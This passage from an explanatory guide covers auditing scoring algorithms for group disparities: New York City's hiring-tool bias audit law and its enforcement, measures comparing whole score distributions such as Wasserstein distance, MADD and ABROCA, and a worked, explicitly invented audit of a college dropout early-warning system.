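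About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the type of data was unclear in the rest. The rule allows test data when there are too few real records. Some of the test data was useless for evaluating the tool. In one case, for example, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function.

### How often ratios fell below four-fifths

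In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. An earlier study of 13 reports found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit may contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%.

Some low ratios will be due to chance, particularly in small groups. DCWP's worked example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selects 7, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor could leave this group's ratio out under the 2% rule, but would then publish no comparison for these women.

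Missing information about applicants is a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several there were far more of these applicants than of those who had. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, the tool selected s of them, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between

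s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

if all the unknown applicants belong to that group. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and there are 50 more applicants of unknown sex. The published ratio for women is 0.80. If the 50 were all women, the women's selection rate would be between 27% and 60%, which is between 0.53 and 1.2 times the men's rate.

On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures are worst cases, because they assume that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants assigned to the group. An auditor could narrow the range by publishing the scoring rate of the unknown applicants, which the rule doesn't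 require.

### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When the staff rang the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

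According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The count therefore doesn't show how many other employers should have published an audit and didn't. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law and so gains from stricter enforcement.

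DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and conduct more thorough reviews. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. In earlier testimony, DCWP had said that it was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources.

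The department has since become more active overall. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner at the start of 2026, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, and expects more investigations. The Chief reported in October, in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The city has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

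Stricter enforcement could lead to more audits and more accurate ones, but it would not by itself reveal disparities at cutoffs other than the median. An employer that uses a scoring tool to interview only the top few per cent of applicants can still comply by publishing the share of each group that scores above the median.

### The federal order on disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, or unequal effects without proven intent. Several agencies have since gone further. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In its June opinion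 against the 1978 hiring guidelines, the Justice Department also argued that courts should presume that aptitude tests and similar procedures are job-related (Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, 2026).

The order doesn't repeal Local Law 144. It directs federal agencies, while the city enforces its own law, which requires employers to publish ratios but doesn't make a low ratio illegal. The planned withdrawal of the 1978 guidelines wouldn't change the calculation either, because the city never adopted their 0.8 threshold.

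A low published ratio is now less likely to lead to a federal investigation, which leaves enforcement to private lawsuits and state and city agencies. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this matters especially for AI, and sees existing civil rights law as one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated tools until Congress passes new laws.

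The federal retreat may also affect which groups auditors compare. The city's rule takes its sex, race and ethnicity categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large employers report the make-up of their workforce. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted on 21 July 2026 to scrap the form and then invited public comments. If the form is scrapped, auditors can keep using its categories, but the city may need to write them into its own rule.

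## Measures that compare whole distributions

New York City's rule compares hiring scores at a single cutoff, the median. An auditor who doesn't know which cutoff matters can compare the groups over the whole range of scores instead. AucDI and PfDI do this with ratios of selection rates, but most measures use differences, either in selection rates or in scores.

The narrow and wide groups from earlier both have normally distributed marks with a mean of 50, but their standard deviations are 8 and 12. They are a useful test because comparing their means shows no difference.

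### Quantile gaps

A **quantile gap** is the difference between two groups' marks at the same quantile.

| Quantile | Narrow group | Wide group | Wide minus narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.4 | 22.1 | −9.3 |
| 10% | 39.7 | 34.6 | −5.1 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 60.3 | 65.4 | +5.1 |
| 99% | 68.6 | 77.9 | +9.3 |

The signs show that the group with the wider spread is behind at the bottom and ahead at the top. The OECD's gaps between boys and girls at the 10th and 90th percentiles are the same kind of measure.

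The drawback is that the tails contain few people. With 100 people in each group, the gap at the 10% quantile has a standard error of about 2.5 marks, so an auditor could only just distinguish the true gap of 5.1 marks from chance. The 1% quantile would depend on a single person in each group.

### The distance between two curves

Suppose an auditor plots both groups' cumulative distribution functions on one chart, with marks along the bottom and the share of each group at or below each mark up the side. The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance** is the largest vertical gap between the curves:

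KS = max |F_A(x) − F_B(x)|, over all marks x

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference in selection rates that any cutoff could produce. For the narrow and wide groups it is about 0.10. This gap occurs at a pass mark of 40.3, where 11.3% of the narrow group and 21.0% of the wide group fail. A pass mark of 59.7 gives an equal gap in the opposite direction.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance depends only on the order of people's scores, so it stays the same if an auditor gives letter grades different numerical values. But it can miss large relative differences in the tails. At a pass mark of 30, the wide group fails 7.7 times as often as the narrow one, yet the gap between their failure rates is only 4 percentage points because few people in either group score that low.

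The **Wasserstein distance** is the total area between the two curves, which equals the average size of the quantile gaps. For two groups of equal size, an auditor can calculate it by sorting each group's marks, pairing them by rank and averaging the absolute differences. For the twenty exam marks at the start, the absolute differences are 31, 8, 3, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 8 and 7, which average 8.4 marks. With their signs, the differences add up to 0, so the two means are equal.

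For the narrow and wide groups, each quantile gap is 4 marks times the number of standard deviations from the mean. The absolute value of that number averages 0.80, so the Wasserstein distance is about 3.2 marks. Unlike the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the Wasserstein distance reflects how far behind people are. In the exam example, the student with 22 marks contributes 31 of the 84 marks of difference, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would still be 0.40 if that student had got 52.

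**Strong demographic disparity** compares each group's selection rate with the rate for everybody pooled. The auditor averages each group's gap over all cutoffs on the scale, weighting them equally, then adds up the groups' averages. For two groups, the total equals the Wasserstein distance divided by the length of the scale. Han and colleagues' average gap in selection rates, described earlier, is the same calculation for scores between 0 and 1.

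For the narrow and wide groups it is 3.2/100, or 0.032. This figure is small partly because it includes cutoffs such as 5, which nearly everybody passes, and 95, which nearly everybody fails. An auditor who knows that the cutoff will be near 35 should care much more about the gap there.

### The chance of outscoring someone from the other group

Another measure is the probability that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. It is easy to explain, and it shows which group tends to do better. For two normal groups it is

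P(B outscores A) = Φ((μ_B − μ_A)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

The narrow and wide groups have equal means, so the result is 0.5, the same as for two identical groups. The wide group's members lose as many of these comparisons as they win, however spread out the group is.

In the exam example, the probability that a student from group B outscores one from group A is 0.635. This correctly reflects group B's lead among most students, but it doesn't show how low the score of 22 is, because the student with that score would lose all ten comparisons even with 52 marks.

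### Who is behind, and where

Absolute distances such as the Wasserstein and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances have no direction, so they would be the same if the narrow and wide groups were swapped. Very different problems can also produce similar distances. In the middle column of the next table, both groups have a standard deviation of 10, but one averages 3.2 marks more than the other.

| | Equal means, unequal spread | Equal spread, means 3.2 marks apart | Twenty exam marks |
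|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 3.2 marks | 3.2 marks | 8.4 marks |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Strong demographic disparity | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| Probability of outscoring | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The Wasserstein distance is the same in the first two columns. In the second column, however, one group is behind at every quantile, and adding 3.2 marks to each member's score would close the gap. Adding the same marks to the wide group's scores would not close the gap, because that group is already ahead at the top. An auditor who reports a distance should therefore also report the signed quantile gaps or show the chart of the two curves.

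### MADD: comparing histograms of predictions

Universities and online course providers use models to predict which students will pass or drop out, and researchers in this field have developed two measures of their own. In 2023, Verger, Lallé and colleagues, in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, proposed the Model Absolute Density Distance, or **MADD**. The auditor divides the scale of predicted probabilities, from 0 to 1, into bins of equal width and works out what share of each group falls in each bin. MADD is the sum of the differences:

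MADD = Σ |share of group A in bin k − share of group B in bin k|

The measure is 0 if the two histograms are identical and 2 if no bin contains members of both groups. The calculation below is for the narrow and wide groups, with marks divided by 100 and grouped into ten bins. The upper half of the scale mirrors the lower half.

| Score | Narrow group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 (two bins) | 0.0% | 0.6% |
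| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 9.9% | 15.5% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 39.4% | 29.8% |

The differences over both halves add up to 0.39. Half of that total, about 19%, is the share of either group that would have to change bins for the histograms to match. MADD therefore detects unequal spread. Its inventors also recommend plotting the histograms to look for "unequal treatment", where one group gets lower predictions on average, and "stereotypical judgement", where a model gives many members of a group the same few predictions.

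MADD does not depend on how far apart the bins are. Suppose a model gives everyone in one group a 0.705 chance of passing and everyone in the other 0.715. With bins 0.01 wide, MADD is 2, the worst possible value, although the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. With bins 0.1 wide, MADD is 0.

Verger, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*, therefore use software that calculates MADD for many bin widths, instead of one fixed width, and picks the range over which the result is most stable. This would not fix the problem in the example above, where MADD stays at 2 for most narrow widths, but it protects the auditor from an unlucky choice of width.

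### Results on two Open University courses

Verger and colleagues tried MADD on two courses at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The courses, one in social sciences and one in science and technology, each had nearly 8,000 students. Four simple models predicted who would pass, using information such as students' earlier education and how often they clicked on course material. The models also had access to each student's sex, disability and how deprived their neighbourhood was.

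Across both courses, MADD ranged from 0.46 to 1.85. The highest value was for logistic regression in the social sciences course, comparing students from more and less deprived areas. At that value, the two groups' histograms overlap by only 7.5%. The decision tree, trained on the same data, had a MADD of 0.85 for the same comparison, so the choice of model mattered a great deal.

A high MADD doesn't prove that a model is wrong, because the calculation leaves out whether students passed. Verger and colleagues made this choice deliberately, arguing that recorded results in education may reflect past discrimination, so an audit shouldn't treat them as the truth. The field's other measure is based on the opposing argument that if one group really does drop out more, a model that must give both groups the same predictions can't direct enough help to the group that needs it.

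### ROC curves that cross

Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, consider a model fair if it predicts equally well for each group. Their measure starts from the **ROC curve** (receiver operating characteristic). To draw one for a dropout model, an auditor plots the true positive rate (the share of future dropouts the model flags) against the false positive rate (the share of other students it flags) at every cutoff on the risk score.

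The area under this curve, or **AUC**, summarises how well the model separates students who drop out from those who stay. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dropout has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen student who stays. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Researchers often compare AUC between groups, but two groups can have the same AUC even if their curves have different shapes.

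Suppose that among women, half of the future dropouts have higher risk scores than anyone who stays, and the other half have the same distribution of scores as the women who stay. Among men, half of those who stay have lower risk scores than any dropout, and the other half have the same distribution of scores as the dropouts.

| Staying students wrongly flagged | Female dropouts flagged | Male dropouts flagged |
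|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

The AUC is 0.75 for both sexes, but the ROC curves cross where a third of the students who stay are wrongly flagged. If the college can tolerate only a few false alarms, it finds a much larger share of the women who need help than of the men, but if it can tolerate many, it finds a larger share of the men. These differences cancel out in the AUC.

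Gardner and colleagues prevent this by ignoring the sign. The Absolute Between-ROC Area, or **ABROCA**, is the area between the two curves:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt

where ROC(t) is the true positive rate when the false positive rate is t. In the example it is 0.17, compared with an AUC difference of 0.

### What ABROCA showed in 44 online courses

To test the measure, Gardner and colleagues rebuilt five dropout models from earlier research and applied them to 44 large online courses. The models used the first three weeks of activity to predict whether a student would still be in the course in the final week. The researchers trained the models on about 3.1 million students and tested them on another 1.1 million. They guessed students' sex from their names and left out anyone whose name was ambiguous.

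| Model | Average AUC | Average ABROCA |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.035 |
| Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.035 |
| Support vector machine | 0.69 | 0.031 |
| Classification tree | 0.72 | 0.028 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.56 | 0.018 |

In one business course, the neural network's curves for men and women met at four points and were far apart elsewhere, so the problem of crossing curves can arise in practice.

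The naive Bayes model was the fairest by this measure, but it was barely better than guessing. A model that guessed at random for everybody would have an ABROCA of 0. Among the other four models, the most accurate was also the fairest, and across all courses and models the correlation between AUC and ABROCA was only 0.03. Gardner and colleagues conclude that developers need not give up accuracy to get a fairer model.

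ABROCA was higher in courses where men were a very large majority and in courses where they made up less than about 45% of students. The models may have learned less about whichever sex had fewer students. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, because it takes many students to estimate an ROC curve accurately. However, the test data averaged about 25,000 students per course.

### Why the two student measures disagree

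Verger and colleagues also calculated ABROCA for the Open University models. These are the results by neighbourhood deprivation in the social sciences course, with MADD from the later study:

| Model | MADD | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| Decision tree | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.87 | 0.02 |

Logistic regression and the decision tree look equally fair by ABROCA but very different by MADD. Both results can be correct because a ROC curve depends only on the order of scores within a group. If a model added 0.2 to the predicted chance of passing for every student from a deprived area, nobody's rank within that group would change, so the ROC curve and ABROCA would stay the same, while MADD could rise to its maximum.

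ABROCA can miss differences in error rates at the cutoff used for decisions. Gardner and colleagues describe it as covering every possible threshold, but it compares the groups at equal false positive rates, which may require a different cutoff for each group. If a college uses one cutoff for everybody, two groups with identical ROC curves can have very different error rates. An auditor who knows the cutoff should also check the error rates there.

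### Why chance inflates absolute distances

Chance can make the measured signed gap between two groups too high or too low, and these errors cancel over many samples. An absolute distance can't be negative, so when the true distance is 0, any chance difference makes the measured distance too high.

If two groups of 100 people are drawn from the same population, and half the population passes a cutoff, the expected difference in the groups' pass rates is 0, but the expected absolute difference is 5.6 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest absolute difference at any cutoff, so its average is higher, at about 0.12 (12 percentage points). This is more than the true distance of 0.10 between the narrow and wide groups. With 10,000 people in each group, the average distance due to chance would fall to about 0.012.

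Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, used simulations to measure how sample size affects ABROCA. They generated students in two groups for whom the model was equally good, with an AUC of 0.8, so the true ABROCA was 0. They then trained a logistic regression on 80% of the data, calculated ABROCA on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000.

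A perfectly fair model tested on 1,000 students typically has an ABROCA about as high as those in the Open University study, which had around 1,500 test students per course. The 0.03 for logistic regression could easily be due to chance. With 100 test cases, the middle 95% of the simulated values started at about 0.03, so a researcher who relied on such a range might wrongly conclude that a fair model is unfair.

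The problem was worse when 90% of students belonged to one group or had the same outcome, and worst when both were true. Dropout data are often imbalanced in both ways, because there can be few dropouts and few minority students. ABROCA came close to the true difference in AUC when the samples and the differences between groups were larger. It is therefore least reliable when auditors most need it, when the groups have similar AUCs.

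MADD has the same weakness, and narrow bins make it worse. If a model's predictions are spread evenly over the scale and follow the same distribution for two groups of 200 students each, MADD averages about 0.24 with ten bins and 0.77 with a hundred. In the Open University's science course, searching for a better bin width lowered logistic regression's MADD for disability from 1.12 to 0.92. Only about 120 students in the test data had declared a disability, so a hundred bins would have held, on average, little more than one of these students each.

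Verger and colleagues are more optimistic about small samples. In their simulations, MADD was off by 0.08 with 403 students and by 0.03 with 2,981. But the two groups they simulated were very different, with a true MADD of about 1.19. When groups differ that much, chance errors in many bins cancel, so these simulations provide little evidence about how MADD behaves when a model is fair.

### Testing a distance by shuffling

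The permutation test described earlier, which shuffles the group labels many times, can show how large a distance chance alone would produce. Borchers applies it to ABROCA in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. Each student keeps the same prediction and outcome, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher ABROCA than the real groups.

Shuffled groups have the same sizes as the real ones, so chance inflates their distances in much the same way. The test also doesn't assume that ABROCA follows a standard distribution. Borchers tried four, including the normal distribution, and none fitted. If dropout rates differ between the groups, it is safer to shuffle group labels separately among students who dropped out and students who stayed, so that each shuffled group keeps its real number of dropouts.

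The same method works for any distance. In the exam example, more than a third of the ways to divide the twenty students into two groups of ten give a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.40 or more. So an auditor couldn't conclude from those marks alone that the groups' distributions really differ.

A permutation test limits false alarms, but it still needs enough data to detect real differences. In Borchers's simulations, an auditor needed about 1,000 test cases to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.1. Even 2,000 were too few for a difference of 0.05, or for a difference of 0.1 when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data. Many studies that found no significant unfairness may have been too small to detect it.

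Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, recommend confidence intervals instead of p-values, because people often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of fairness. Their simulations use signed gaps, which show the direction of a difference as well as its size. In one simulation, the error rate was 10% for everyone, but one group had only ten of the 1,000 students. In 90% of runs, the gap in false positive rates was between 11.5 points in the small group's favour and 18.8 points against it.

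One suggested method is **bootstrapping**, which draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the measure on each one to see how much it varies. This suits signed measures such as quantile gaps. It is riskier for absolute distances, because each resample adds chance differences to those already in the data, so both ends of the resulting confidence interval can be too high.

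Small groups cause problems even for simpler measures. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, show that sample size alone can bias common measures of a classifier's accuracy, which matters when an auditor compares a large group with a small one. Dividing people by several attributes at once also soon produces small groups, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proposes statistical tests adapted to the size of each subgroup.

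### Large gaps over a narrow range

An average over all cutoffs can hide a large gap at a few of them. Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, give an example from the Adult data on incomes, where they compared an existing method for training fair models with their own:

| | Existing method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the curves | 0.066 | 0.072 |
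| Largest gap | 0.240 | 0.136 |

The existing method does slightly better on average, but an unlucky cutoff would select men and women at rates 24 points apart.

The largest gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which has the opposite fault. If one group's scores are all 0.705 and the other's all 0.715, it is 1, although no cutoff outside that tiny range separates them. Jin and colleagues therefore look for gaps that persist. For each point on the scale, their measure takes the smallest gap within a distance ε on either side, and then reports the largest of these values:

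MCDP(ε) = max over y₀ of [min of |F_A(y) − F_B(y)| for y within ε of y₀]

When ε = 0, this measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. When ε = 0.05, it is 0 for the two groups at 0.705 and 0.715, and about 0.07 for the narrow and wide groups, because their failure rates differ by at least 7 percentage points at every pass mark from 35 to 45.

Whether to ignore narrow gaps depends on how people use the scores. An employer with a cutoff of 0.71 would select everybody in one group and nobody in the other, and an auditor who used ε = 0.05 would miss this disparity. A positive ε makes the most sense when nobody has fixed the cutoff and tiny differences in scores are meaningless.

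### Methods that fall back on the mean

A complicated measure can still compare little more than averages. One approach estimates a **density ratio**, which is how many times as common each score is in one group as in the other. A ratio of 1 at every score means the distributions are identical. Researchers estimate the ratio by training a second model to predict a person's group from the score.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) tested how much the choice of second model matters. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets, including one for predicting law students' grades, and ranked them from most to least fair. They then repeated the ranking with different second models.

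| Second model, compared with logistic regression | Law school | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lasso | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.84 | 0.11 | −0.49 |
| Polynomial kernel | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.13 |

The figures are rank correlations, so 1 means the same order and a negative number means the order tends to reverse. Ridge and lasso, which are closely related to logistic regression, produce almost exactly the same order as it does. The two kernel methods, which can fit curved patterns, often produce a different order. An auditor could therefore change which model looks fairest by switching the second model.

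The agreement among the first three is less reassuring than it looks. A plain logistic regression can only fit a probability of group membership that steadily rises or falls with score. In the narrow and wide groups, people with very low or very high scores probably belong to the wide group, while those near 50 probably belong to the narrow one. No steady rise or fall fits this pattern, so the regression finds no relationship and estimates a ratio of 1 everywhere. The same happens whenever two groups have equal means, whatever their spread. Adding the squared score to the regression would let it detect the difference in spread.

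The name of a measure can also be misleading, because a test based on a distance between distributions may check only their means. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance to test whether a model meets a chosen fairness criterion. In its case study of Portuguese secondary school pupils, the criterion is that boys and girls have equal mean predicted final grades, regardless of how spread out each group's predictions are.

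## Carrying out a disaggregated audit of an algorithm used in education

Measures of distance can show that two groups' scores are distributed differently, but not why. A common reason for a wide spread is that a group contains subgroups with different averages. A **disaggregated audit** is a way to find such subgroups by reporting the results and the shape of the distribution separately for each group and subgroup.

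### How subgroups create spread

Suppose a group of students averages 70 marks. Everyone may be close to 70, or half may average 60 and the other half 80. A group's variance always splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance inside the subgroups + variance of the subgroup averages

The variance of a group's marks is the sum of the variance within its subgroups and the variance between their averages, and larger subgroups get more weight in both. If a group with an average of 70 is made up of two equal halves that average 60 and 80, each with a standard deviation of 6 marks, the variance within the halves is 36 and the variance between them is 100. The total is 136, which gives a standard deviation of 11.7, and nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the difference between the halves' averages.

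With two subgroups, the between-subgroup part of the variance is w(1 − w)d², where w is one subgroup's share of the group and d is the gap between their averages. A small subgroup therefore adds little. If 5% of students average 20 marks less than the rest, the gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 400 = 19 to the variance. If the standard deviation within each subgroup is 10, the whole group's standard deviation rises only from 10 to 10.9, which few auditors would notice.

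A histogram can also hide subgroups. Two equally large subgroups with normal scores and the same standard deviation produce two humps only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. The halves averaging 60 and 80 are easy to see if each has a standard deviation of 6, but they merge into one hump if it is 12.

For yes/no outcomes, a group's rate fixes its variance, so an auditor can't use the spread to detect differences between its subgroups. The auditor has to know which subgroups to look for and split the data by them.

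### The Asian American category

American education statistics have often put people of Asian origin in a single group, sometimes with Pacific Islanders. The Southeast Asia Resource Action Center's *Data Disaggregation* (2013) objected that federal rules at the time required states and school districts to report all Asian students under one heading, which covered more than 48 ethnicities.

The combined figure looks excellent. In 2024, 59.1% of Asian American adults aged 25 or over had at least a bachelor's degree, according to Postsecondary National Policy Institute's *Asian American and Native Hawaiian/Pacific Islander Students in Higher Education* (2026). Figures for separate subgroups, which Postsecondary National Policy Institute (2022) took from the federal education statistics agency, are slightly older:

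| Adults over 24 | Bachelor's degree or higher |
|---|---|
| Asian Indian | 74% |
| Korean | 56% |
| Japanese | 52% |
| Burmese | 21% |
| Hmong | 18% |
| Laotian | 18% |
| Cambodian | 16% |
| All Asian Americans (2019) | 54.6% |

A group that was half Asian Indian American and half Cambodian American would have a degree rate of 45%, and its yes/no column would look the same as that of a group in which everyone had a 45% chance of a degree.

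A small population has little effect on a combined figure. According to the Postsecondary National Policy Institute, 57.8% of Asian American adults and 19.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander adults had a degree in 2023. But there were about 30 times as many Asian Americans, so combining the two populations would lower the Asian American figure by only about one percentage point.

Recent state data show the same pattern. NextShark's *California’s Asian American education success story leaves some communities far behind* reports that 61% of working-age Asian Americans in California have a degree, compared with fewer than 30% of Cambodian, Hmong and Laotian adults. An auditor who finds good results for "Asian students" therefore can't assume that Hmong students share them. The figures don't measure how well American schools teach these adults' children, because many of the adults may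 have gone to school abroad.

### Name the decision and its cutoff

Many schools and colleges use early-warning systems to predict which students will drop out, so that staff can offer help. An audit of such a system should start by finding out what staff do with the predictions, because the same score can help a student, harm them or have no effect.

Auditors can find it hard to learn which scores lead schools to act. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a risk category and an estimated chance of graduating on time for pupils in grades 6 to 9. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department didn't tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically record what the schools did. An auditor of such a system would have to ask schools which pupils they contacted, and test several cutoffs if the answers varied.

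Where staff do have a rule, the time they have limits where they can set the cutoff. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied a public college in Ontario where advisers receive lists of students at risk. They consider it realistic to flag between 8% and 25% of students. One fairness method they tested flagged about half of all students, more than the advisers could have handled.

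### Choose the outcomes and errors

An early-warning system can miss a student who needs help, or flag one who doesn't. A missed student gets no call from an adviser. A wrongly flagged student takes up an adviser's time and may feel singled out. An auditor should report both errors, but missing a student who needs help is usually worse.

An audit report should describe these errors in plain words, because their technical names depend on what the model predicts and are easy to misread. McConvey and colleagues' model predicts success, so they call a missed student a false positive, while a researcher whose model predicts dropping out would call the same student a false negative.

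The auditor also has to check what counts as dropping out. The Ontario college counts students as unsuccessful if they fail, withdraw or transfer to another institution, so a student who leaves for a better university is recorded the same way as one who failed every course. Past help can also distort the records. If the college flags a student, helps them and they graduate, the flag looks like a false alarm in the data. McConvey and colleagues couldn't correct for this because they had no record of who got help.

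They couldn't examine the college's own software either, so they built a similar model from 168,550 student records, using only information available at enrolment. They trained it on about half the records and tested it on a separate quarter. The table gives the results after they adjusted the model's predicted probabilities to match the success rates in the data.

| | Flagged | Unsuccessful students missed | Successful students flagged |
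|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 21% | 43% | 6% |
| 25 to 35 | 9% | 62% | 2% |
| Over 35 | 9% | 67% | 3% |
| Men | 23% | 41% | 7% |
| Women | 12% | 56% | 3% |
| Domestic students | 24% | 44% | 8% |
| International students | 8% | 56% | 2% |

The model misses a larger share of struggling students among women, older students and international students. An auditor who looked only at who gets flagged might worry instead about men, young students and domestic students. The exact figures may not apply to the college's own system, because McConvey and colleagues couldn't compare its predictions with the model's.

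### Describe each group's scores

The next step is to plot each group's scores and report the count, mean, median, standard deviation and 10th and 90th percentiles. In this invented example, a college gives 4,060 new students a risk score from 0 to 100, and advisers contact everyone who scores 60 or more. They have time to contact about 520.

**Invented specimen: results by sex**

| | Men | Women | Sex not recorded |
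|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,000 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Mean score | 45 | 45 | Withheld |
| Median score | 45 | 45 | Withheld |
| Standard deviation | 12.0 | 14.6 | Withheld |
| 10th percentile | 30 | 26 | Withheld |
| 90th percentile | 60 | 64 | Withheld |
| Flagged at 60 or more | 211 (10.6%) | 303 (15.2%) | Withheld |
| Dropped out | 300 | 300 | Withheld |
| Dropouts missed | 150 (50%) | 150 (50%) | Withheld |
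| 95% interval for share missed | 44–56% | 44–56% | Withheld |

Women's scores are more spread out than men's, and the system flags more women than men, although equal numbers drop out. It wrongly flags 153 women and 61 men. An ordinary audit might overlook this difference because men and women have the same mean and median score, and the system fails to flag half the dropouts of each sex.

### Test nearby cutoffs and split by subgroup

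The auditor then repeats the calculation with slightly higher and lower cutoffs and splits each group by other recorded attributes, in this case age.

**Invented specimen: share of dropouts missed, by sex and age**

| | Students | Dropouts | Missed at a cutoff of 55 | Missed at 60 | 95% interval at 60 | Missed at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 25 | 1,600 | 240 | 35% | 50% | 44–56% | 75% |
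| Men 25 and over | 400 | 60 | 35% | 50% | 38–62% | 75% |
| Women under 25 | 1,600 | 240 | 30% | 44% | 38–50% | 65% |
| Women 25 and over | 400 | 60 | 60% | 75% | 63–84% | 88% |

The system misses three-quarters of the older women who drop out. Their results are the worst at every cutoff, so the choice of 60 doesn't explain the problem. Age alone doesn't explain it either, because age makes no difference among men.

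Older women's scores average 37 and younger women's average 47, with a standard deviation of 14 in both subgroups. The total variance of women's scores is 212, of which 196 is within the age groups and 16 is between them. The variance of men's scores is 144, which is 68 lower. The age gap accounts for only 16 of that difference, so the auditor should keep looking for the source of the other 52, which could be other subgroups or scoring noise.

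The auditor should also check whether a score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose that among women who scored from 55 to 59, 9 of the 20 older ones dropped out, but only 33 of the 171 younger ones did. The system would probably be underestimating older women's risk, although 20 students is a small sample.

The college can use these figures to choose a remedy. Lowering the cutoff to 55 for everybody would flag about 900 students, far more than the advisers can see. Lowering it only for older women would add 20 students to the list, 9 of whom were going to drop out. The college would need to check whether the law allows separate cutoffs. Otherwise it could ask the vendor to find out why the scores are too low.

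### Look at the worst-served students

Subgroup averages can still hide individuals, and an auditor can only split data by attributes the college has recorded. It therefore also helps to read the files of the dropouts who got the lowest risk scores and look for what many of them have in common, such as caring for children or taking evening classes.

This can turn up subgroups that nobody had thought of. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, point out that vulnerable subgroups may not be known in advance and defining them by hand tends to produce many small ones.

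But anyone who searches a list of extreme cases will find some pattern by chance. The auditor should use half the records to find possible subgroups and the other half to test them, or check the pattern in the following year's intake.

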